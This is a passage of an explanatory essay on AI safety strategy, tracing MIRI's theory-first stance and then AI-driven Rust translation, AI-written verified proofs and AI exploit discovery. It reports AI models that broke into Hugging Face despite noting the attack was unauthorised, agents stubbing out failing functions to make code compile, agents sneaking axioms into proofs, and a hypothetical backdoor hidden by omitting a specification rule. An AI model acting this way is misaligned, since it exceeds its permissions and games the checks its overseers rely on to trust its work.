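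Some commenters on Ammann's reply argued about whether such narrow guarantees count as AI safety. One thought that better software security would be excellent but wasn't really an AI safety programme, though it could form part of one. Another replied that a developer might build a powerful and well-behaved model and plan to use it to reduce the danger from others, but a hostile state might then steal a copy and use it for the opposite purpose. A secure operating system would help prevent that theft.

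## Why did some AI safety researchers put theory before secure engineering?

These researchers thought the biggest obstacle to AI safety was a lack of understanding. Nobody could describe a safe advanced AI precisely enough for an engineer to build one, even with perfect tools. Researchers at MIRI therefore spent most of their effort on mathematics and philosophy, and left better programming languages and operating systems for later or for other people.

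The argument for putting theory first is strong when applied to tools for building the AI system itself. It is a much weaker reason to neglect tools for keeping out thieves and containing AI systems, because people can build those without a theory of intelligence.

### The argument in four steps

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts recur in MIRI's documents and in discussions among people who followed its work:

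1. People and money are scarce, so AI safety researchers should work on the tightest bottleneck.
2. Nobody yet knows how to write the specification of a safe advanced AI.
3. Better languages and proof tools help people carry out a design, but they can't carry out a design that nobody has.
4. So work on those tools should wait until the theory exists.

The rule about bottlenecks comes almost directly from Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, an online question session that month, Soares (2015) listed "always attack the biggest constraint" among the lessons MIRI had learned, and contrasted it with the common habit of doing everything that seems important enough. The rule assumes that people can switch to working on the bottleneck, and often they can't. MIRI later wrote that, for years, the only people it knew how to use to speed up its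 research were an unusual kind of mathematician. A compiler engineer who spent those years on a safer language therefore diverted only the money for their salary from the theory.

The rule can also mislead when the later work is slow. Suppose the theory takes 15 years and the tools take 10. If work on both starts now, both will be ready in 15 years, but if the tools wait for the theory, they won't be ready for 25. Soares's 90 per cent range for the arrival of advanced AI was 5 to 80 years, so a ten-year delay could easily have mattered.

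To show how hard it is to specify a goal, Soares used the example of an AI system that makes as much diamond as possible. Even with unlimited computing power, Soares wouldn't have known how to write a program that reliably pursued this goal. Suppose the program initially models the world as atoms, and its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later it learns that atoms have nuclei. A person would see that "carbon" now means a nucleus with six protons, but the program might classify none of these nuclei as true carbon and search the universe for some. A proof that the program follows its goal correctly wouldn't prevent this. The missing specification wouldn't matter, though, if an AI system could learn what people want without one.

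The claim about tools would be false if building them helped people discover the design. And the conclusion doesn't follow if the same tools have other uses, such as protecting a model's weights.

### Flare, a language for an AI that would rewrite itself

In July 2001, MIRI, then named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, launched one of its earliest projects, the programming language Flare. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, calling the existing programming tools for AI inadequate.

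Flare's main purpose was to let an AI system read and change its own code, and it had little in common with a secure language like Rust. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes rules called invariants, such as "this function changes nothing outside itself". An AI system could try out a change to its code and reject the change if it broke a rule. But the designers did not want to stop programmers from writing bad code, and they meant to keep dangerous features available. The protection would also have been temporary. Under the plan in Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), the AI system would eventually abandon Flare and rewrite itself in machine code, the processor's own instructions, where Flare's rules would not apply.

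*Goals of Flare* contains something like the theory-first view. It estimates that 90 to 97 per cent of self-improving AI is cognitive science and has very little to do with programming languages. If language problems make up 10 per cent of the work, even a language that eliminated them all would leave the other 90 per cent. The institute started with a language anyway because it expected language problems to matter most at the beginning, before the AI system could understand code for itself.

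Flare seems never to have become a finished language, and it isn't clear why work on it stopped. The most likely reason is that the institute's aims changed, though this is a guess from the dates. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky had believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, but he decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the problem of making AI safe around 2003. A language for speeding up self-improving AI would have looked much less attractive after that. Flare wasn't a secure language, so its end tells us almost nothing about whether secure languages are worth building.

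### The 2009 exchange on secure operating systems

In December 2009, people on LessWrong, an online forum where many of MIRI's supporters met, discussed computer security more directly in CannibalSmith's *Open Thread* (2009), a page for general conversation. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, had asked for more discussion of a scenario in which a dangerous AI system rapidly gains power. A user called Johnicholas pointed out that the world already had experience with computer worms, which also spread without control. Johnicholas asked whether defences such as isolated networks, a variety of machines, limits on the rate of traffic and detection of unusual traffic were cheap ways to reduce the risk of human extinction.

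Dai replied that they were the opposite, "high-cost/low-return". Companies and governments already had strong reasons to protect their networks and spent billions of dollars doing so, yet human attackers, some of them amateurs, still got in. Hundreds of millions of other computers had no protection because their owners didn't know how to provide it or saw no need. Dai had gone into cryptography partly to reduce the danger from AI and thought cryptography had worked fairly well, at least against people. But he thought the rest of computer security was in terrible shape and saw little hope of much improvement for decades.

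Another user then asked about object capabilities. Dai's answer was more tentative than the harsh verdict on defences against worms. The idea had sounded good to Dai, but it was outside Dai's field, and Dai didn't know why so few people had adopted it. Dai doubted that any security measure could substantially reduce the risk without a huge cost. Dai thought somebody should work out the real costs and benefits of secure operating systems if there were enough resources, but that doing so was a "pretty low" priority as things stood.

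The questioner blamed inertia and the extra understanding such systems demand of users. ChrisHibbert named people still working on the idea, including Mark Miller at Google, who later co-wrote the paper by Peterson and colleagues on cyberattack and AGI. Paul Crowley had hoped for a secure operating system called Coyotos, but now thought it very unlikely to appear. One of the idea's main proponents had joined Microsoft, and the questioner hoped this would push free software to catch up. The user gwern doubted that Microsoft would ever go far enough for that.

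Dai's point about incentives is serious. If billions of dollars hadn't fixed the problem, a small charity's money would make little difference. But total spending is a poor guide to what a particular project can achieve. Most of a company's security budget protects that company, and no single company gains much by making everyone's software safer. The seL4 kernel and its proof took only about 25 person-years. Dai's forecast was also too pessimistic for some products, since Android's developers cut its memory vulnerabilities by more than four fifths in five years. But the break-ins of 2026 suggest that the forecast was roughly right for computers in general.

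Vladimir Nesov went further than Dai and couldn't imagine secure software bringing any benefit, however much effort went into it. He argued that even with perfect security, an AI system could earn money online and buy computing power. He also argued that people would eventually lose control, because safeguards control what an AI system does without changing its values. When Johnicholas pressed him to grant at least some benefit, Nesov answered that people can only win or lose, but he allowed that small changes can affect the probability of winning. This is a large concession, because if secure software stops one theft or delays one escape until somebody understands AI better, it has raised that probability even without solving the problem of values.

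### Should safety come first, or easier problems?

Morrisett and Pierce both told Muehlhauser that adding security to finished software works badly. Yudkowsky thought the same about making AI safe. In an October 2013 debate, whose transcript MIRI (2014) published, he argued that a designer who starts with a safe architecture can then leave many of its parts unconstrained, and that it is much harder to build a powerful system first and add safety afterwards.

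Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether this made every learned component dangerous, including a vision system. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with learned vision, since it only identifies what is in front of the AI system, but wanted much more rigour in any part that chooses actions or rewrites the system's code. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, was less sure that safety had to come first, and thought developers could add it later if people did more safety research beforehand.

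Steinhardt developed this view in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) summarised. He wanted researchers to approach the hard problem through easier ones such as program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a specification. They could then work up gradually from the systems of the time to more complex ones, instead of reasoning abstractly about an AGI that did not yet exist.

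Steinhardt agreed with MIRI that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets formal requirements, but much worse at writing requirements that match what people want. They disagreed about what to do. Steinhardt thought people could start on that problem right away, using ordinary software, and pointed Muehlhauser to a tool called Daikon, which monitors a program as it runs and lists rules that held every time. After a month of monitoring the shop's refund software, Daikon might list the rule that no refund exceeds the price paid, which belongs in the specification. It might also list the rule that no refund exceeds £200, merely because nobody had returned anything more expensive. A person would still have to choose which rules to keep, but that is easier than writing them from scratch.

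Muehlhauser was sympathetic, and thought program synthesis might prove more useful than decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Decision theory was one of MIRI's main subjects, but Steinhardt thought it probably wouldn't be relevant at all. Muehlhauser sketched an AI system modelled on a computer running seL4, in which a small, formally verified core would make the decisions and engineers could use whatever methods worked for vision and movement. But he noted that program synthesis and analysis already received far more investment than work aimed explicitly at safe AI. A self-improving AGI also seemed a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because developers couldn't simply test it, switch it off, adjust it and test again.

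That last objection is fair, and learning to specify refunds may never help anyone specify honesty. But the easier work is still worth doing, because it makes the shop's refunds safer. ARIA's recent move from ambitious models of the physical world to cybersecurity also fits Steinhardt's guess about where progress would come first.

### Design before verification

In 2015, Soares saw a larger role for tools than the four steps suggest. He expected MIRI's work to be mathematical until researchers understood the problems much better and could solve simplified versions of them, after which programming would become "much more essential". One questioner hoped to make computer-checked proofs easier to write, partly by letting people state claims in something close to ordinary language. Soares doubted the part about ordinary language, but called easier theorem provers "a worthy goal". He considered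 it premature to build components for a real AGI while nobody knew what its architecture would be.

Soares compared MIRI's position to that of Andrey Kolmogorov, the mathematician who gave probability theory its modern foundations. If someone had asked Kolmogorov how the theory would help people in the future, he could sensibly have answered that he was still working out what "probability" meant. Soares accepted that good theory might bring AGI closer, but thought it would be better to have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years, with 19 spent on hacks and one on patches.

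In another question session, a MIRI staff member wrote that the main challenges seemed to be "ones of design rather than verification" (MIRI, 2016). The staff member thought researchers first had to work out what properties a safe system should have and what those properties assume about the world. Answering those questions in formal detail would get them most of the way to a design, even if they could only ever give statistical guarantees about the finished system.

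For a sandbox, by contrast, it is easy to specify that the model inside must not reach the internet, but hard to get a large amount of software to enforce this. Verification and safer languages address the enforcement problem. MIRI's statement can therefore be right about AI systems without giving a reason to put off work on sandboxes.

### Dewey's doubts about the theory

Even someone who accepts the rule about bottlenecks may think MIRI picked the wrong bottleneck. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI money despite strong reservations about its work. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's technical AI safety programme, explained some of these reservations in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for its search for a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason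 and make decisions.

Dewey and colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, and settled on a simple one. The argument is that some advanced AI systems will be impossible to correct once they are capable enough, and that developers who don't understand how such a system should reason will make many design mistakes, when even small ones could be disastrous. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would prevent them.

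One reason to doubt the theoretical research was that it had no precedent. The closest existing work included AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that would need unlimited computing power. Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used such a complete description to fix a real AI system or avoid a problem in designing one. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their responses suggested that the research had little potential compared with other technical work on AI safety.

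Dewey also thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would only need to understand human values well enough to ask when it was unsure and to avoid manipulating the people who answered. Dewey put the chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help developers at about 20 per cent if people did little other safety research, and at about 10 per cent given the alternatives. Dewey still wanted the theory to get some funding, because hardly anyone else was working on it.

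None of this was an argument for secure operating systems. Dewey thought the theory was probably not the bottleneck, but he wanted researchers to work on training methods instead.

In its reply to Dewey, MIRI compared small early mistakes in AI design to a decision made in the early 1970s about the C language. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte and doesn't record the text's length, so a program that copies the text can easily overflow a buffer. This decision still causes vulnerabilities. The comparison is a good argument for care at the start, but it also counts against making tools wait for theory. C's designers could have avoided the mistake without a deep new theory, by storing the length in front of the text. Once programmers had written billions of lines of C, the mistake was extremely hard to undo.

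### What the engineers changed

MIRI did start recruiting engineers before it had a finished theory. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that its senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner. They began new lines of research that year, and in 2018 MIRI appealed for software engineers. The engineers would build programs to test the researchers' ideas quickly. Many of these programs would be in Haskell, which has a strong type system.

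This changed who could contribute, but the goal was still what MIRI called "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Its researchers were looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights a little at a time. They did not expect the results to classify images soon, and they were not trying to make the world's computers more secure. MIRI had given up the idea that programming must wait for theory and was now using programming to look for the theory.

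Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, joined MIRI in November 2018 with a project much closer to secure engineering. MIRI described it as a new language and supporting software to help people write very complex programs "with known desirable properties". But MIRI said this work was independent of its new research directions and not part of its core research. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor, provided the initial funding. Hiring Kmett shows that MIRI valued such tools, but not that it ranked them above theory.

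### What deep learning did to the argument

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has since produced very capable AI systems without the theory that MIRI was looking for. MIRI had warned that this could happen, so it doesn't refute MIRI's argument. In its 2018 appeal, MIRI pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that humans use birth control even though evolution selected for reproduction. Training might likewise produce a capable system whose aims differ from the ones its developers were training for.

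Dewey's doubts have held up well in one respect. Dewey thought MIRI's theory was least likely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017, and today's leading models developed directly from the methods of that time. Training on human feedback, which is related to the approach Dewey preferred, became standard but hasn't brought the confidence Dewey hoped for. Some of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and carried on. MIRI's researchers can fairly reply that the understanding they wanted is still missing.

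Deep learning also undermined the idea of a small verified core. Muehlhauser, in his sketch, and Yudkowsky, in his answer to Amodei, both assumed that the part of an AI system that sees would be separate from the part that decides. In a modern model, one network interprets images, makes plans and writes code. Engineers can't verify its decisions by proving a few thousand lines of code correct, because the decisions come from the weights. They can still put a verified gatekeeper or a secure kernel around the network, but safety then depends more on the surrounding software than Muehlhauser had imagined.

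The biggest change is that AI systems came before the theory and the tools. The theory-first argument makes most sense if people work out the theory, then build the tools, and only then build the AI system. AI developers already need software to protect weights and keep sandboxes closed, and they can specify much of what that software should do without answering any question about the nature of intelligence.

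### When the theory may not arrive in time

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's judgment that the most exciting of the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares thought the whole field was working to a deadline and that a project moving too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might have succeeded eventually.

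The programme that failed combined theory with engineering, and MIRI continued some of its purely theoretical work, so this was not a fair test of one against the other. But the failure does matter for the decision to postpone work on tools. Suppose, for example, that the theory has a 30 per cent chance of being finished before AGI arrives. A tool that is useful only for building an AI system from that theory then has a 70 per cent chance of being wasted, whereas a secure kernel that also protects model weights is useful whether or not the theory is finished in time.

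By 2024, MIRI had made its own research a lower priority than policy and public communication. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), judged it very unlikely that researchers would learn to make AI safe in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would instead seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

Bourgon's two conditions for ending the halt were that people understand such systems drastically better, which is the old concern with theory, and that they be able to secure them against malicious or careless people. Researchers could no longer leave security until the theory was finished. Security would also matter during the halt, because an agreement to stop building more powerful models would do little good if thieves could steal existing ones.

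## Has AI made secure software cheap enough to build?

Until recently, the main obstacle to secure software was a shortage of skilled labour. Morrisett didn't think anyone could realistically rewrite the 50 million lines of Windows XP in a safer language, and specialists took years to prove the seL4 kernel correct, though it had only about 10,000 lines. AI has removed much of this obstacle. In 2026, AI agents translated more than half a million lines of code into Rust for about 31 cents a line, and two researchers used agents to prove a small kernel correct in 102 days.

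These successes involved software with excellent tests or an unusually clear purpose. For most old software, it is still expensive to work out exactly what the program should do, to check that a new version does it, and to get people to install the new version.

### Translation and proof

AI models now do two jobs that used to need rare specialists. In translation, a model rewrites an existing program in a safer language, and tests compare the behaviour of the two versions. In verified programming, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.

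Suppose the shop wants to replace the old C program that calculates its refunds. A model can translate the program into Rust, and an engineer can run both versions on 10,000 past orders and compare the amounts. If the versions differ only for orders paid partly with a gift card, and the 10,000 include no such order, the engineer won't notice. A model could instead write a new refund program with a proof that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. That proof covers every possible order, but it doesn't show that customers get the refunds they are owed, because a program that never refunded anyone would also meet the specification.

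### Translating C into Rust

Programmers could already translate C into Rust automatically with c2rust, but its output follows the original C so closely that it is hardly any safer. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the example of a tiny C program that greets the user by name. c2rust turns it into more than 30 lines of Rust that rely on unsafe code and, like the original, crash if the user gives no name.

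Language models can do better because they can often infer what the programmer intended. Wallach gave Google's Gemini a password-checking C program to translate into Rust. The C program copies the user's input into an eight-byte buffer, and a long input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. The Rust version doesn't have this flaw. It also exits quietly if the user gives no password, whereas the C version would probably crash. That is an improvement, but in a large program somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour are acceptable.

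Wallach manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) at DARPA, the agency behind the helicopter trial. DARPA's *TRACTOR* gives the goal as code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. Six teams began work in June 2025. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one of them, from four universities, received $5 million. The teams combine language models with older methods in different proportions. For example, Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a system that rewrites code in small steps and checks the model's work with conventional program analysis, because models working alone make unpredictable mistakes. When Wallach gave his talk, DARPA had tested the teams only on small programs written for the tests, and he thought it was too early to say who was ahead.

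### Half a million lines in 11 days

Some companies didn't wait for specialised translators. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory as C does, and they kept having to fix use-after-free errors and memory leaks. In May 2026, they adopted a Rust version that AI agents had written. Bun (2026), the team's account of the project, describes the main steps:

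1. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how to express the patterns in the old code in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other agents.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust's compiler needs to know.
3. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. Two further copies reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
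4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents fixed the remaining bugs until the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform.

The port of Bun took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model fees. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and said the team would never have spent that long on it. The new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5 per cent faster in the team's benchmarks. About 4 per cent of its code was in unsafe blocks, mostly to communicate with C and C++ libraries. Anthropic owns Bun and had an interest in showing what its model could do. However, Bun's code is public, so outsiders can check the result.

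Bun was an unusually good candidate for translation because its test suite makes over a million checks that work whatever language the program is written in. Wallach points out that old software often lacks good tests.

Other companies have done similar work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub used agents to write 800,000 lines of Rust, a project it couldn't have afforded without them. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports that the work took three months.

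Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* explains that the aim was to remove memory vulnerabilities. Google checked the new version with differential fuzzing, feeding both programs a huge number of strange inputs and looking for differences in what they did. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the original, but that people still had to supervise the AI.

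A library like giflib is small but matters for security because it is a parser, a program that turns raw data into a form other software can use, and the data often comes from strangers. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80 per cent of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. If that is even roughly right, a program's owner could remove much of the danger by translating only the parsers, which are a small part of the code.

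### The Great Refactor and the cost of a line

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed doing this for the world's most important open-source libraries. Its *The Great Refactor* (August 2025) calls for a new non-profit organisation to translate 100 million lines into Rust before 2030. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, roughly 70 per cent of it for expert staff. The staff would choose libraries that many other programs depend on, that have little money for security, and that have good enough tests to check a translation. They would start with parsers, network software and basic system tools, and would help the libraries' maintainers adopt the new versions.

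IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability causes an average of $4.8 million in losses, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Removing one would save about $27,000 (0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000), so the project would have to remove about 74,000 vulnerabilities, or 740 per million lines of code, to save $2 billion. That is plausible, since Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ code was close to 1,000 per million lines. But nearly all of the saving depends on the assumed exploitation rate, which is hard to know.

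The Great Refactor does not seem to have received funding. Google's work on giflib applies much the same idea on a small scale, but companies have the strongest reasons to translate code they use themselves. IFP wanted public money for the libraries that no company has enough reason to pay for.

IFP's budget can be checked against the Bun port. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the original code had 535,496 lines, so the $165,000 in model fees came to about 31 cents a line. The table applies this rate and three others to a program the size of Windows XP. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year is converted to dollars at an assumed $300,000 per engineer.

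| Basis of estimate | Cost per line | Cost of 50 million lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Industry estimate for rewriting by hand | $1,000 | $50 billion |
| Sumner's estimate for rewriting Bun by hand | $1.68 | $84 million |
| IFP's budget, including staff | $1.00 | $50 million |
| Model fees for the Bun port | $0.31 | $15 million |

The two estimates for rewriting by hand differ by a factor of about 600. One reason may be that the industry figure covers badly tested code that the engineers don't know, but Sumner may also have been optimistic. AI made translation either thousands of times cheaper or only about five times cheaper, depending on which estimate is closer. Even the smaller saving was enough for the team to complete in 11 days a project they would otherwise never have attempted.

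The 31-cent figure leaves out the wages of the people who ran the port, the 11 rounds of security review that followed, and the years of work that went into Bun's tests. An operating system would also be harder to test, because it has to work with thousands of devices. Still, Microsoft could easily afford any of the three lower figures, so the labour of writing the code is no longer a good reason to call such a rewrite unrealistic.

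### Programs that come with proofs

AI has also become much better at verified programming. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' success at adding proofs to Dafny programs rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. It also tested models on writing both the program and the proof, using 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models produced a program with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus complete many routine proof steps automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself.

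Those tasks mostly involved single functions, but real programs contain many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) therefore tested agents on 43 whole projects with 2,705 specifications in total. For example, one specification for a small banking program requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The agents had 90 minutes to write each project and prove that it met all of its specifications. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, finished 27 projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8.

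GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, but even one unproved specification can leave a serious bug undetected. To prove the hardest specifications, agents had to find facts about the whole program and use them in many proofs, but they often tried to prove each specification separately. Newer models have since appeared, and 90 minutes isn't long for this kind of work, so these scores probably understate what agents could do by December 2026.

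Agents do much better when experts have already decided what to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general-purpose agent proved every statement the researchers had selected from several expert-written libraries. Whenever the checker rejected a proof, the agent saw where it had failed and tried again, up to 30 times.

### A kernel proved in 102 days

The most impressive AI-written proof so far covers a whole kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a kernel for teaching students how operating systems work. It has only 6,657 lines of code, but it includes a file system and runs on several processor cores at once, neither of which the seL4 proof covers.

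The xv6 proof covers the compiler's output, as seL4's proofs do for some processors. It also covers power cuts, which can interrupt the kernel at any moment. The proof implies that if a user types `echo hello world` and no error occurs, the only reply the computer can display is "hello world". While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel, including one that could make a new program run instructions left behind by an earlier one.

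The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof, and the two researchers typed about 6,000 prompts. If both researchers worked full time, they verified between 7,000 and 12,000 lines of code per person-year, depending on whether they took weekends off, compared with about 300 for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 figure includes designing and writing the kernel. seL4 also has a confidentiality proof, which the xv6 kernel doesn't have yet. At 10,000 lines per person-year, verifying all 20 million lines of Linux would take 2,000 person-years, compared with 67,000 at seL4's rate. It would probably take more than 2,000, because larger programs have more parts that affect each other.

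Model fees per line were probably far higher for xv6 than for Bun. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The xv6 agents used fewer new input and output tokens than Bun's, but about 2.6 times as many cached tokens (text that a model rereads at a lower price), after a correction for missing records. At Bun's prices, the xv6 fees would have been at most 2.6 times Bun's $165,000, or about $430,000. That is up to $65 a line, roughly 200 times the Bun port's cost per line.

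Maintaining the proofs now takes less work too. Changing one line of a kernel can alter processor instructions throughout it, and people would be reluctant to repair every affected proof by hand. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, an AI agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

However, the researchers had to do most of the planning. The agents at first described the file system in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and couldn't finish the proofs until the researchers made them use ideas such as "file" and "directory". Several times an agent spent days adding intermediate results without getting closer to its goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame this partly on themselves, because they hadn't understood the problem well enough to say precisely what they wanted.

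### The problem of what to prove

As Ammann expected, the specification matters more now that proofs take less work. In the conversation with Muehlhauser, Morrisett warned that defining what it means for a real system to be correct may be as complicated as writing the system again. *Pre-QED* (2026) makes a similar point about recent attempts to verify open-source libraries. One project saves work by generating specifications from existing tests, but each specification covers only the order in which the test calls the library's functions. If the test opens a file, reads it and closes it, the proof won't cover a program that tries to read the file after closing it.

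A specification can also leave out something so obvious that nobody thinks to include it. In a few of the projects that Ye and colleagues studied, agents replaced an efficient method with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. The new programs met every specification because none required speed. The xv6 theorem restricts what the computer may display but doesn't require it to display anything, so a kernel that froze would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the kernel to check for this.

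The researchers nearly missed a worse mistake. Agents had proved that the file system would survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, so it guaranteed nothing about the user's files. An agent had recorded the problem in its notes, but in a long list of minor details that the researchers hadn't read to the end. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the work was complete.

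Some large mistakes can be found without anyone reading the notes. If two parts of a kernel have specifications that don't fit together, the proof of the whole kernel will fail. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But neither check can detect a specification that is consistent and achievable but describes the wrong thing.

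### Behaviour that no test covers

Translation has a similar problem, since the old program is often the only full description of what the new one should do. Bun's tests included over a million checks but missed 19 mistakes that users or developers found later. In one case, the instruction to update a list of files was inside a debugging check. Zig ran the instruction in every version of the program, but Rust leaves such checks out of finished versions, so the list was no longer updated. If the shop's refund program recorded each payment inside a check like this, a faithful-looking translation could fail to record a refund and pay it twice.

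Agents can also satisfy an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, some replaced functions with errors with empty placeholders. The tests would have caught most of these placeholders, but a library with few tests would have much less protection.

A rewrite can also introduce new security flaws. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has replaced its basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions. Botmonster Tech reports that Ubuntu's Rust tools have had 44 security advisories, none for memory errors. This is good evidence that Rust prevents memory errors as intended, but also that rewriting mature software can bring back other kinds of flaws that people spent years removing from the old version.

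### Getting the new version into use

Someone also has to accept the new code and keep it working. IFP thinks human review now takes more time than the translation. The change to Bun added over a million lines, far more than a person could review carefully, and the team relied largely on tests and other copies of Claude to check it. The volunteers who maintain a small C library may not know Rust.

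Speed can be another obstacle because translated programs can be slower than the originals, although Bun became slightly faster and giflib stayed about the same. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) studies the causes of these slowdowns and how to reverse them.

In some industries, regulators or customers require evidence that software and the tools used to build it meet a safety standard. Wallach notes that car makers can already buy Rust compilers that meet their industry's standard, but that suppliers were still planning equivalents for aircraft, trains and spacecraft. Cheaper translation doesn't make this certification much faster. It also doesn't help if a power company keeps using the old version for fear of disrupting a working system. IFP expects slow updates to limit the benefits of its own proposal.

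### Code from a model that nobody trusts

An AI model that writes a company's software could insert a backdoor, because somebody tampered with its training or because it has harmful aims of its own. Rust's compiler would prevent the model from hiding a memory error in ordinary safe code, but not from leaving out a permission check. Tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that opens only for one secret password. Having another copy of the model review the code may not help either, since it could have the same aims.

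A checked proof gives much better protection, because nobody has to trust its author. Suppose the shop's specification requires that only the customer who placed an order can read it. If a model adds a secret password that opens every order, the program breaks this rule for at least one input, so there is no valid proof that it meets the specification.

The shop does have to check that the model hasn't cheated, for example by adding an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete, Ye and colleagues' graders rejected 14 per cent because the agent had tried to cheat. One of the xv6 agents changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't recognised. Such tricks are fairly easy to catch, since a computer can list every axiom a proof depends on.

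A wrong specification is much harder to catch, because the checker doesn't test it. If an untrustworthy model also writes the specification, it can leave out the rule that its backdoor breaks, and unlike the xv6 agent, it won't mention this in its notes. So people still have to read the specification. For xv6, this means reading about 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines describing the processor, rather than 1.6 million lines of proof.

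## What has AI-driven attack changed about the urgency?

AI has made it easier to build secure software and to attack insecure software. By mid-November 2026, people had catalogued more than twice as many vulnerabilities that year as in all of 2025, mostly with AI's help, and anyone could download a model that builds working exploits. Some large companies now fix their own software far faster than before. Volunteer maintainers and the owners of machines that are hard to update are falling behind, so eliminating whole classes of flaw has become most urgent for their software.

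### What AI systems could do by late 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes it as the first model that could build a sophisticated exploit from start to finish by itself. Anthropic's progress report on the partners' work, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites outside testing by AISI, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks with many steps. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier using Claude Opus 4.6.

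Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, and one did within about five months. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu used its new model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A 12 per cent success rate is enough for an attacker who can easily discard the failures.

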